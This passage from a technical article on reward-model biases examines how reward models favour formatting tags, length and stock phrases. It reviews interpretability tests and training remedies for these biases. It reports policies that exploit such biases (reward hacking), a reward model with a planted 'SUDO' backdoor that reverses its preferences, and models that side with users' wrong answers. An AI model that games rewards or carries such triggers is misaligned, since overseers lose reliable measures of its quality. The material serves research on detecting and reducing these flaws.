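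Exact replacement can also miss a bonus. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for correct reasoning and 5 points if the response contains an opening tag, a closing tag or both:

| Tokens replaced | Score | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | |
| Opening tag | 7 | 0 |
| Closing tag | 7 | 0 |
| Both tags | 2 | 5 |

Each tag appears unimportant because the other is enough to earn the bonus. If the model instead required both tags, replacing either would lower the score by 5 points, and the two effects would add up to 10 points, even though the bonus is only 5. Researchers therefore have to replace the tags both one by one and all together.

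The choice of null token matters too. Wu and colleagues used the padding token, which almost never appears inside a response. They also trained policies with token rewards based on other null tokens. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was 53.8% with the padding token, 52.5% with the average of all embeddings, 51.4% with a list of zeros, and 50.3% with the marker that ends a turn. They suggest that the end marker did worst because it signals a finished response, which is part of what a reward model judges. The null token should therefore have no structural meaning, especially when the tokens under test are tags.

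The same experiments show that the influences contain useful information. Accuracy was 48.0% with rewards for final answers only and 50.6% with an added reward for each step. It rose to 53.8% when the tokens with the most influence on a step's reward received a larger share of that reward. But these averages don't show that the influences are right for any particular response. Also, if the reward model relies on a tag, the tag will have a large influence, and this method will give it extra reward during training.

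### What a heat map can prove

A heat map of exact influences proves only that a particular replacement in a particular response caused the score to change by a given amount. It doesn't prove that a token with no influence is harmless, as the redundant tags show, or that the model rewards a tag with a large influence for being present, since the tag may be a readout position.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what a map should look like when a reward really is about format. The researchers trained policies with several rule-based rewards and directed each reward mainly to the tokens it concerned. To find those tokens, they had the policy process its own response with and without the information that one rule uses, such as a description of the required format, and measured how much its predictions changed at each token.

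The format reward's weight on the think tags was three times their share of the tokens when the policy had to call software tools, and twice their share when it had to write database queries. The reward for a correct query result put little weight on the tags, but its weight on the selected columns was twice their share. A learned reward for correctness should resemble the query-result reward, so a map that looks more like the format reward's is a reason for suspicion.

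However, the threefold share measures changes in a policy's predictions rather than contributions to a reward model's score, so it is not a threshold. The format rule in the tool task checked only the tags, yet if the tags made up 5% of the tokens, three times their share would be only 15%. For a fairer comparison, developers could train a small reward model on a format rule alone and map its scores by the same method.

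The experiment also shows how fast a policy can learn format when the reward falls on the right tokens. After ten training steps, Zhai and colleagues' policy used the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for a policy whose rewards were spread evenly over the response. The developers wanted the policy to learn this format, but a policy might learn to exploit an unintended bonus for tags just as fast.

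### From the scalar head back into the layers

A token map says nothing about which layers of the model are involved. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called the MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running list of numbers, and the scalar head reads the final list at the last token. The score is therefore a sum of contributions:

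$$R = \langle u, h_0 \rangle + \sum_{\ell} \big( \langle u, a_\ell \rangle + \langle u, m_\ell \rangle \big) + b$$

where $u$ holds the head's weights, $h_0$ is the starting embedding, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $\ell$, and $b$ is a constant. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, calls this component attribution.

The sum shows which parts wrote the score into the final list, but a late layer may only be passing on what an earlier one detected. Activation patching tests for causes by running the model on two responses, copying a part's output from one run into the other, and measuring how much the score changes. Nadaf needed about 10 seconds per pair for attribution and about 30 minutes to patch all 64 parts of a 32-layer model.

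Nadaf compared the two methods on two 8-billion-parameter reward models, an older Skywork-Reward model and ArmoRM. The final MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. But the parts with large contributions were not the ones with large patching effects. The average rank correlation between contribution and patching effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork pair, the final MLP contributed most to the score (5.6 points) but had almost no patching effect, while patching the first MLP moved the score by 30.3 points.

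Nadaf concludes that attribution can't replace patching, and attributes their disagreement to redundancy, since other parts of the model can compensate for changes to a late one. The evidence is thin because each model's average covers only three pairs. The patching results also need careful interpretation. Scores within the helpfulness pairs differed by 6.4 points on average, so a shift of 30.3 suggests that the swap created a state unlike any the model normally encounters. This is plausible because the two responses had different words in the same positions, and the first MLP depends heavily on the exact words. *reward-lens* includes a check that flags such states.

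Tags allow a cleaner experiment because two versions of a response can be identical except for the tags. Suppose a correct response scores 6.0 with its usual tags and 2.1 with renamed tags that occupy the same number of tokens. If copying one layer's representation of the closing tag from the first run into the second raises the score to 5.5, the representation at that position and layer accounts for 3.4 of the 3.9 points lost. Researchers can then copy the closing tag's representation from a correct response into one with the same tags but corrupted reasoning. If this closes most of the gap between the two responses' scores, the tag's representation contains information about the quality of the reasoning.

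*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that patching shows a causal contribution under one setup, not the model's whole method, and that results can change with the choice of inputs and metric.

### Probes and concept directions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a representation contains some piece of information, such as whether a response has tags. It is usually a single direction $p$ in the space of hidden representations. High accuracy is weak evidence of a problem, since almost any language model will represent whether a conspicuous string is present. If $p$ is at right angles to the head's weights $u$, the final representation can contain that information without affecting the score.

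Nadaf therefore measured the alignment between $u$ and six concept directions, then added each direction to the model's internal state in varying amounts. In the Skywork model, all six raised the score in proportion to the amount added. Nadaf treats this as causal evidence, but it adds little to what the alignments already showed. For every concept, the slope was 2.8 to 2.95 times the alignment, as one would expect if the added direction reached the head almost unchanged. The directions for confidence and hedging, which should be near opposites, raised the score by similar amounts (0.77 and 0.71 points per unit). They may share some other property that the model rewards, so a direction's name does not reliably describe what it represents.

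### Removing one direction from five reward models

Fein and colleagues went further and removed such directions. They took the average final representation of responses with a feature, subtracted the average for responses without it, and scaled the result to length 1 to get $p$. They then "nulled" the direction in every response they scored:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

With a linear head, this gives the same scores as replacing the head's weights $u$ with $u - (u \cdot p)\,p$. It also makes the two groups used to build $p$ have equal average scores, whatever caused the gap between them. If the tagged responses in those groups also contained better reasoning, nulling would remove some of the reward for reasoning. The two groups should therefore contain the same responses with and without tags, and the test should use new responses.

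Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four stronger ones, three from Skywork's second generation and one from the Allen Institute for AI. For length, they built $p$ from the verbose and concise correct solutions described earlier. These are the shares of cases in which each model preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one, before and after nulling:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
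|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Nulling closed most of the gap in four of the five models. DeBERTa's apparent skill with verbose solutions disappeared along with its preference for length, which suggests that its scores had never depended on the mathematics.

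A second bias was against expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After nulling, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. But nulling also weakened a preference that the paper considers right. On questions the models answered correctly, most models preferred the direct answer to the hedged one in over 90% of cases before nulling, but in only 56% to 77% afterward.

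The third bias was the position of the correct answer in a list of options. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions was 27.7 points, and nulling reduced it to 4.3. Nulling did not remove this bias from every model, since the Skywork Llama model's standard deviation went from 7.6 to 7.7.

Removing all three biases lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, nulling length raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but this gain came entirely from DeBERTa. Accuracy hardly changed for the four stronger models.

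Fein and colleagues report that a linear edit did not fix two other biases, one of which was agreement with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model could otherwise judge correctly, the five models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Nulling the agreement direction often also reduced agreement with correct suggestions. On mathematics questions, it cut the Allen Institute model's agreement with correct suggestions from 96% to 28% and raised its agreement with wrong ones from 76% to 89%.

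The other was a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models had their highest positive correlation with the same language model, Qwen2.5 7B (0.18 to 0.37). Responses typical of that model may also have been better, so part of the correlation may reflect quality.

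To support the division, they trained linear classifiers to detect each bias and retrained them after removing one direction. For length, the AUC fell from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77. For agreement, the two kinds were hard to separate even before the removal (AUC 0.49–0.77). For style, the AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, which is as low as for length, so this test alone doesn't show that style is harder to remove.

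Fein and colleagues did not test tags. A fixed bonus for a fixed string seems likely to behave like length, and one direction might be enough to remove it. A bonus that is deserved only when the prompt asks for tags is more like agreement, since a single edit to the head could remove the bonus both where it is deserved and where it isn't.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes require someone to name the feature first. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features from a model's hidden representations without labels, and rewrites each representation as a sum of the few features active in it:

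$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is its strength, and most of the strengths are zero.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used such dictionaries, with 16,384 features each, to detect inputs that make four reward models reverse their rankings. It started from response pairs that a model ranked correctly and altered them until the order flipped. In one method, GPT-4o paraphrased the most influential words. In another, a program added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. One of the models also had a planted backdoor that reversed its preferences when the prompt contained the word "SUDO".

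The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the flipped pairs from unaltered ones, using either ordinary hidden representations or the sparse features. With human-labelled pairs about harmlessness, its accuracy on held-out pairs was:

| Reward model | Paraphrases, ordinary → sparse | Added phrases, ordinary → sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 50.9% → 94.6% | 68.9% → 93.9% |
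| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 56.1% → 94.9% | 77.5% → 94.9% |
| Beaver, 7B | 54.1% → 92.1% | 78.8% → 95.5% |
| Backdoored model, 7B | 51.4% → 92.7% | 73.6% → 98.2% |

For the backdoor, sparse features raised accuracy from 54.3% to 92.7%. With the Skywork Llama model, a classifier trained on the original phrases still reached 83.1% on new ones. Some of the new phrases looked like labels, such as "Quality tag: LOW". When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 72.5%.

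The advantage may come partly from averaging, not just from sparsity. Both classifiers used averages over all the tokens in a response. A sparse feature is zero or positive at each token, so one strong activation still raises the average, whereas positive and negative values in ordinary representations can cancel out. The comparison also does not show whether the classifier detected the instability or only the alteration, because every altered pair had flipped.

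Suppressing features gives better evidence that they affect the score. In the backdoored model, the researchers suppressed the 200 features whose strength had risen most in altered inputs, and compared this with suppressing 200 random features:

| Alteration | Correct order restored, selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Added phrases | 50.4% | 27.0% |
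| Paraphrases | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The selected features clearly mattered for the backdoor and the added phrases, but not for paraphrases, even though the classifier had detected paraphrases well. Suppressing these features also lowered the Skywork Qwen3 model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to less than 60%.

The added phrases express an opinion about the response, so the study doesn't test formatting. *SteerRM* (2026) comes closer by generating pairs of responses in different formats, finding the sparse features that respond to format and suppressing them. Deciding what a feature represents is still hard. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that a sparse decomposition doesn't determine which feature stands for which attribute, so it trains designated features to track attributes such as length. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses 1,000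 high-reward responses as examples of good reasoning and 1,000 low-reward responses as examples of bad reasoning. All have think and answer tags, but the high-reward ones are longer, so a feature that separates the groups could represent length or completeness instead of sound reasoning.

### Which input test confirms which result

An internal result about tags becomes much more convincing if editing the text produces the effect it predicts:

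| Internal result | Input test |
|---|---|
| A tag token has a large influence | Corrupt the reasoning and keep the tags |
| No single tag token has any influence | Remove all the tags together |
| Patching the tag's position restores the score | Rename the tags and add equally odd strings elsewhere |
| A probe detects the tags | Add and remove the tags and see whether the score moves |
| Nulling a direction removes the tag bonus | Repeat the two-by-two test with the edited model, under prompts that do and do not ask for tags |
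| A sparse feature responds to tags and changes the score | Swap the tags between correct and wrong responses that the dictionary was not trained on |

For the nulled model, the tag effect should shrink while the penalty for an error stays the same. If both shrink, the edit has removed some of the model's sensitivity to errors along with the tag effect.

When patching the reward model's internal features and adding tags to its input give conflicting results, the input test should decide whether the tags are a problem in practice, because a policy can affect its score only through the text it writes. For example, a reward model may contain one tag feature that raises the score and another that lowers it by the same amount. Patching either feature would change the score a lot, but adding tags to a response would not change it. The patching result would still be a reason to test more kinds of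 prompts, because the two effects may not cancel on all of them.

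## Training methods that reduce the reliance

Developers who can retrain a reward model can address the causes of the reliance instead of nulling a direction in the finished model. The model relies on the tag because the tag predicts the label, the loss doesn't penalise its use, and content features get little gradient once the tag separates most pairs.

### Strip, equalise or randomise the tags

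The most direct way to keep a reward model from rewarding formatting tags is to delete them from every response before both training and scoring. If the tags are deleted only before training, the model will have to score tagged responses unlike any it was trained on, and its training will not have constrained those scores.

A second option is to equalise the tags, so that both responses in a pair have them or neither does. The tags then no longer predict the label, but the loss also doesn't constrain the weight the reward model gives them. If the reward model inherited a preference for tags from the language model it was initialised from, that preference remains.

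Randomising the tags constrains the tag weight. For each response, a program chooses with equal probability whether to include tags, regardless of the label. In the earlier two-feature example, the tag difference becomes +1 in a quarter of the pairs, −1 in another quarter and zero in the rest. If the tag weight has reached 1.65 and the content weight 0.62, the average push on the tag weight is −0.17, back towards zero. With equalised tags, the push is zero. Randomising is therefore safer if the model will later score both tagged and untagged responses.

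All three options remove only the tags. If the chosen responses come from a newer language model, their stock openings and typical length still distinguish them from the rejected ones, and the reward model may learn those cues instead.

### Why masking the tags is not enough

If the score is a sum of token-level rewards, leaving the tag tokens out of the sum removes the formatting bonus only if the bonus is on those tokens. Every later token can attend to the tags, so its reward can include the bonus too. In the earlier critic example, an opening tag added 1.60 to the reward at every later token of a 100-token trace, so leaving out the tag would remove about 1% of the total bonus.

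With 2 points for correct reasoning and a tag bonus of 5, masking changes the scores as follows:

| Role of the closing tag | Correct, tagged | Wrong, tagged | Correct, untagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus on the tag itself | 7 → 2 | 5 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Bonus on the words after the tag | 7 → 7 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Readout position | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In the last row, masking removes a legitimate judgement of the reasoning, so the model can no longer rank anything. Masking during training could let the model move that judgement to other tokens. But the tag would still predict the label, so moving the tag's bonus to those tokens would also reduce the loss.

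A reward model with an ordinary scalar head computes its score from the last token, so it has no per-token rewards to mask. Developers could block attention to the tags in every layer, but deleting the tags is simpler.

### Swapping responses between prompts

Stripping artifacts requires listing them first. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reduces the influence of artifacts without such a list. Its method uses the fact that a good answer suits only its own question, while bold text or a stock opening looks the same under any question.

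One method takes each preference pair, borrows the responses to two other prompts, and forms every possible comparison under the original prompt, which adds 14 comparisons. Eight of them compare a response written for the prompt with a borrowed one, and the label favours the response written for the prompt, even if people rejected it in the original pair. The other six compare two borrowed responses and are labelled as ties.

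Suppose every chosen response has a tag and no rejected one does. Before the augmentation, the tag's weight can grow without limit. Afterwards, exactly one response has the tag in nine of the 15 comparisons. The tagged response wins three of these, loses two and ties four. If a tie counts as half a win, it wins five out of nine, so a model that used only the tag would settle at a weight of $\log(5/4)$, about 0.22.

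Liu and colleagues took a random half of the new comparisons and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

The paper's claim that the added data eliminate the influence of artifacts on the preference is too strong. A reward model could give a response 10 points for being on topic and 5 more for a tag, but only if the response is on topic. This model would fit every original pair, every comparison with a borrowed response and every tie. The augmentation therefore rules out a flat bonus for tags but still allows a bonus limited to on-topic responses.

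To test the method, Liu and colleagues added an artifact, the opening "Sure, here is the response:", to 10% of the chosen responses and trained an ordinary reward model and a robust one on the altered data. They then generated 8 or 64 responses to each test prompt with a language model, added the same opening to a random 5% to 50% of them, and counted how often each reward model's highest-scoring response had the opening. If the opening had no effect on the scores, the top response would have it about as often as it occurs in the set. With 64 responses and the opening on 5% of them, a model that always scored responses with the opening above those without it would pick one 96% of the time. The robust model picked responses with the opening less often than the ordinary one did.

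Without the planted opening, best-of-n selection gave these results against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general requests on which a language model acts as judge:

| Reward model | Responses per prompt | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| RRM | 8 | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | 64 | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
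| RRM | 64 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |

The unadjusted win rate rose by only 3 to 5 points, while the adjusted rate rose by 11 to 22. Much of what the method corrected was therefore a preference for length.

The later paper *BiasReducer* used RRM as a baseline. It fine-tuned five existing reward models with RRM's procedure and measured average gains of 4.2 to 4.8 points on three tests of bias. Its own method, which edits only the reward head, gained 6.9 to 18.0 points. The largest gain was on pairs in which style conflicts with human preference, where average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is about chance.

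### Penalising a change of score

A developer can also make it costly for the model to react to an artifact. Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, had a language model paraphrase each training response $y$ into a version $\tilde y$, and trained the reward model to score both alike. Their training data give each response a numerical score $s$, so the loss is

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

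The first term fits the label, and the second penalises any difference between the two versions' scores. Suppose half of the responses have a tag, their labels are 1 point higher on average, and $\tilde y$ differs from $y$ only in whether it has the tag. A model that can use only the tag gives it a bonus of $1/(1+4\alpha)$, which is 1 point without the penalty and about 0.02 at $\alpha = 10$, the strength Wu and colleagues used. If $\tilde y$ is instead a paraphrase that keeps the tag, the bonus stays at 1 point. To target tags, $\tilde y$ should be the same response with its tags removed or added.

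They compared the penalty with plain augmentation, which adds the paraphrases to the training data with the original labels. These are the accuracies on two subsets of RewardBench, before and after the changes in reWordBench:

| Subset | Training | Original | Changed | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| Reasoning | Augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
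| Reasoning | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| Chat Hard | Augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| Chat Hard | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |

The penalty nearly halved the drop in accuracy on Chat Hard, but more than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the changed pairs rose by 3.6 points. The result on Reasoning was better, with a loss of 1.7 points on the original pairs and a gain of 3.2 on the changed ones.

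The drop under paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on the easier chat subset and from 11.8 to 3.9 on the safety subset, but hardly changed on Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4) and rose slightly on Reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). The average drop under all other changes fell on every subset, including from 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the training generalises to changes not included in it. The averages don't show how much the training helped with the swapped answer formats.

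### Pairs that differ in quality

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal remedies into those that weaken the effect of artifacts, such as RRM, and those that strengthen the effect of real quality. Its example of the second kind is Crome, the method that Srivastava and colleagues propose in their work on causal rubrics. Crome has four steps:

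1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or clarity. This list is the causal rubric.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse and change as little else as possible. The better version gets the "chosen" label.
3. The method places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, much as RRM does.
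4. The reward model trains on the original pairs and on those new pairs that an ordinary reward model finds difficult.

For the ties, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A tag bonus of 5 on one of the two answers would raise it to 2.51.

The rewritten pairs counteract gradient starvation because, when both versions keep their tags, only content can explain the label. With the weights from the two-feature example, such a pair pushes the content weight by 0.094, whereas an ordinary pair with the tag on the chosen response pushes it by 0.029. The rewritten pairs don't change the tag's weight, because the tag difference is zero, so the ties are also needed. Srivastava and colleagues found that training without ties did worse than every version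 with them. But if the rewriting model tends to drop the tags when it makes an answer worse, the new pairs will teach the old shortcut. The corrupted expert traces in R-AIRL work on the same principle, but they contain only a few mechanical errors.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the Bradley-Terry loss, the accuracies on RewardBench were:

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
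|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

Crome's lead over RRM comes entirely from the safety questions. On the other three subsets combined, Crome is about a point behind. The reWordBench results are more relevant to artifacts. In a version that compares two answers directly and uses an openly available model for the rewriting, average accuracy on reWordBench was 60.0% with standard training, 64.7% with RRM and 67.9% with Crome.

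### Splitting the representation

Yang and colleagues, whose causal graph separates quality from features such as length and style, build that separation into the reward model. An encoder turns the last token's hidden representation into two shorter lists of numbers, a causal one with 128 entries and a non-causal one with 512. The reward head receives only the causal list. A second head, the adversary, is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal list, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. A decoder must reconstruct the original representation from both lists, so the encoder can't just discard what it removes from one list. An information bottleneck penalty limits how much information each list can hold.

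They repeated the test with the planted opening in a harsher form. The opening went on 80% of the chosen training responses and 20% of the rejected ones, so when only one response had it, that response was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test pairs, 30% of both kinds had it. The baselines were a standard reward model, GoalRM, which adds a contrastive training objective, and InfoRM, which has an information bottleneck but does not split the representation. Average accuracy on held-out pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness was:

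| Reward model | Without the opening | With the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| Split representation | 72.3% | 70.6% |

Two other methods, which used advance knowledge that the opening was the artifact, reached 66.7% and 67.1%. On mathematics, a policy trained with the split model solved 74.0% of the GSM8K and MATH test problems, while one trained with the standard model solved 67.8%. The split reward model took 6.5 hours to train, compared with 6.2 for the standard one.

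The experiment is more convincing than the theory behind it. The loss does not identify which features are causal. A tag that predicts the label helps both the reward head and the adversary, so both parts of the training push it into the causal list, where it should not be. The paper proves that the right split can be recovered, but the proof assumes data from several environments in which the artifacts vary, and a representation that stays the same across them. The planted-opening experiment used a single training set. The bottleneck seems to matter a great deal, because accuracy with the opening fell to 46.0% when the researchers removed the bottleneck from both lists. This effect is hard to explain fully, since a tag takes up very little room in a bottleneck.

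### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues leave the training pairs as they are and change how much each one counts. Before training, simple rules produce edited copies of each chosen response, for example without headings, bullets or stock phrases. During training, the current reward model scores the copies too. The pair's sensitivity $s$ is the average absolute change in its margin, plus an extra penalty for edits that flip the order. Its loss is then multiplied by

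$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

A pair keeps 70% of its weight if an edit changes the margin by 0.3, and 10% if the edit changes the margin by 1 or more.

In the two-feature example, 90% of the pairs have the tag on the chosen response. When the tag's weight is $b$, deleting the tag changes the margin by $b$, so these pairs count $1-b$ times as much as before. In the other 10%, the chosen response has no tag to delete, so the pair keeps its full weight. For a model that uses only the tag, the two groups balance when $e^b = 9(1-b)$, which gives a $b$ of about 0.76 instead of 2.2. This method needs counterexamples in the data. If the tag is on the chosen response in every pair, all the pairs lose weight equally, and $b$ keeps growing, only more slowly.

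Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on human preferences and compared the method with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on easy pairs changed by at most 0.2 points. The smaller model therefore no longer favors the wrong response on hard pairs, but it does no better than chance. The method used 12% to 13% more compute.

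The sensitivities have to be updated during training. Computing them only once, before training, lowered accuracy on hard pairs to 38.5%, below the baseline. Adding the edited copies as extra training pairs also made the results worse, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that plain augmentation helps less than a penalty.

### Accuracy, unknown artifacts and requested formats

Several of these methods lower accuracy on ordinary tests. RRM raised the average on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2% in its original experiments, but accuracy on the Reasoning subset fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The paraphrase penalty lowered accuracy on all four subsets, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Part of such a loss may be harmless, because RewardBench's correct mathematical solutions all have boxed answers, and a model that stops relying on boxes may score lower there without judging mathematics any worse. The loss on safety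 is less likely to be harmless, because the penalty also lowered accuracy on the changed safety pairs, from 75.3% to 73.1%.

Stripping and randomising work only on artifacts that somebody has identified, and DynaCF needs rules for the patterns it edits. Zhao and colleagues used fragments to train their judge to reject empty openings, but those fragments came from a weakness they had already discovered. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to correct known weaknesses. They trained a policy to reply to patients in counselling sessions, and the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. They listed this and other habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, then built about 15,000 pairs in which only the rejected reply had one of these habits. They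 retrained the reward model on these pairs and its original 30,000 or so. Accuracy on test pairs hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after). A new policy still learned to exploit the retrained model, mostly in new ways.

The design may have contributed to this, because the preferred replies in the new pairs had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model and so could carry over any bias that was not on the list. Baldo and colleagues' own solution is to keep looking for biases during policy training. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of responses and may add one new penalty, which a judge then applies to every response. Late in training, the policy averaged 3.84 on an outside counselling benchmark with the penalties and 3.39 without them. The penalties restrain the policy, but the reward model still relies on the same artifacts, and each penalty comes only after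 the habit has appeared.

These methods can also produce a reward model that ignores a format the user asked for. If a prompt requires tags, stripping them hides whether the response follows the instruction. The ties in RRM and Crome can also be wrong, because two off-topic answers are not quite equal if the prompt asks for tags and only one answer has them. Developers can exempt such prompts from stripping, randomising and ties, and add training pairs in which the response that follows the format is preferred. They can also check the format with a separate rule.

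Training with a reward model that is insensitive to the final answer can reduce accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, changing a correct boxed answer to a wrong one lowered InfoRM's score in only 29% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard reward model and 86% for the split one. A policy trained with InfoRM often produced incomplete solutions without the required box, and its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH fell from 66.9% to 48.0%.
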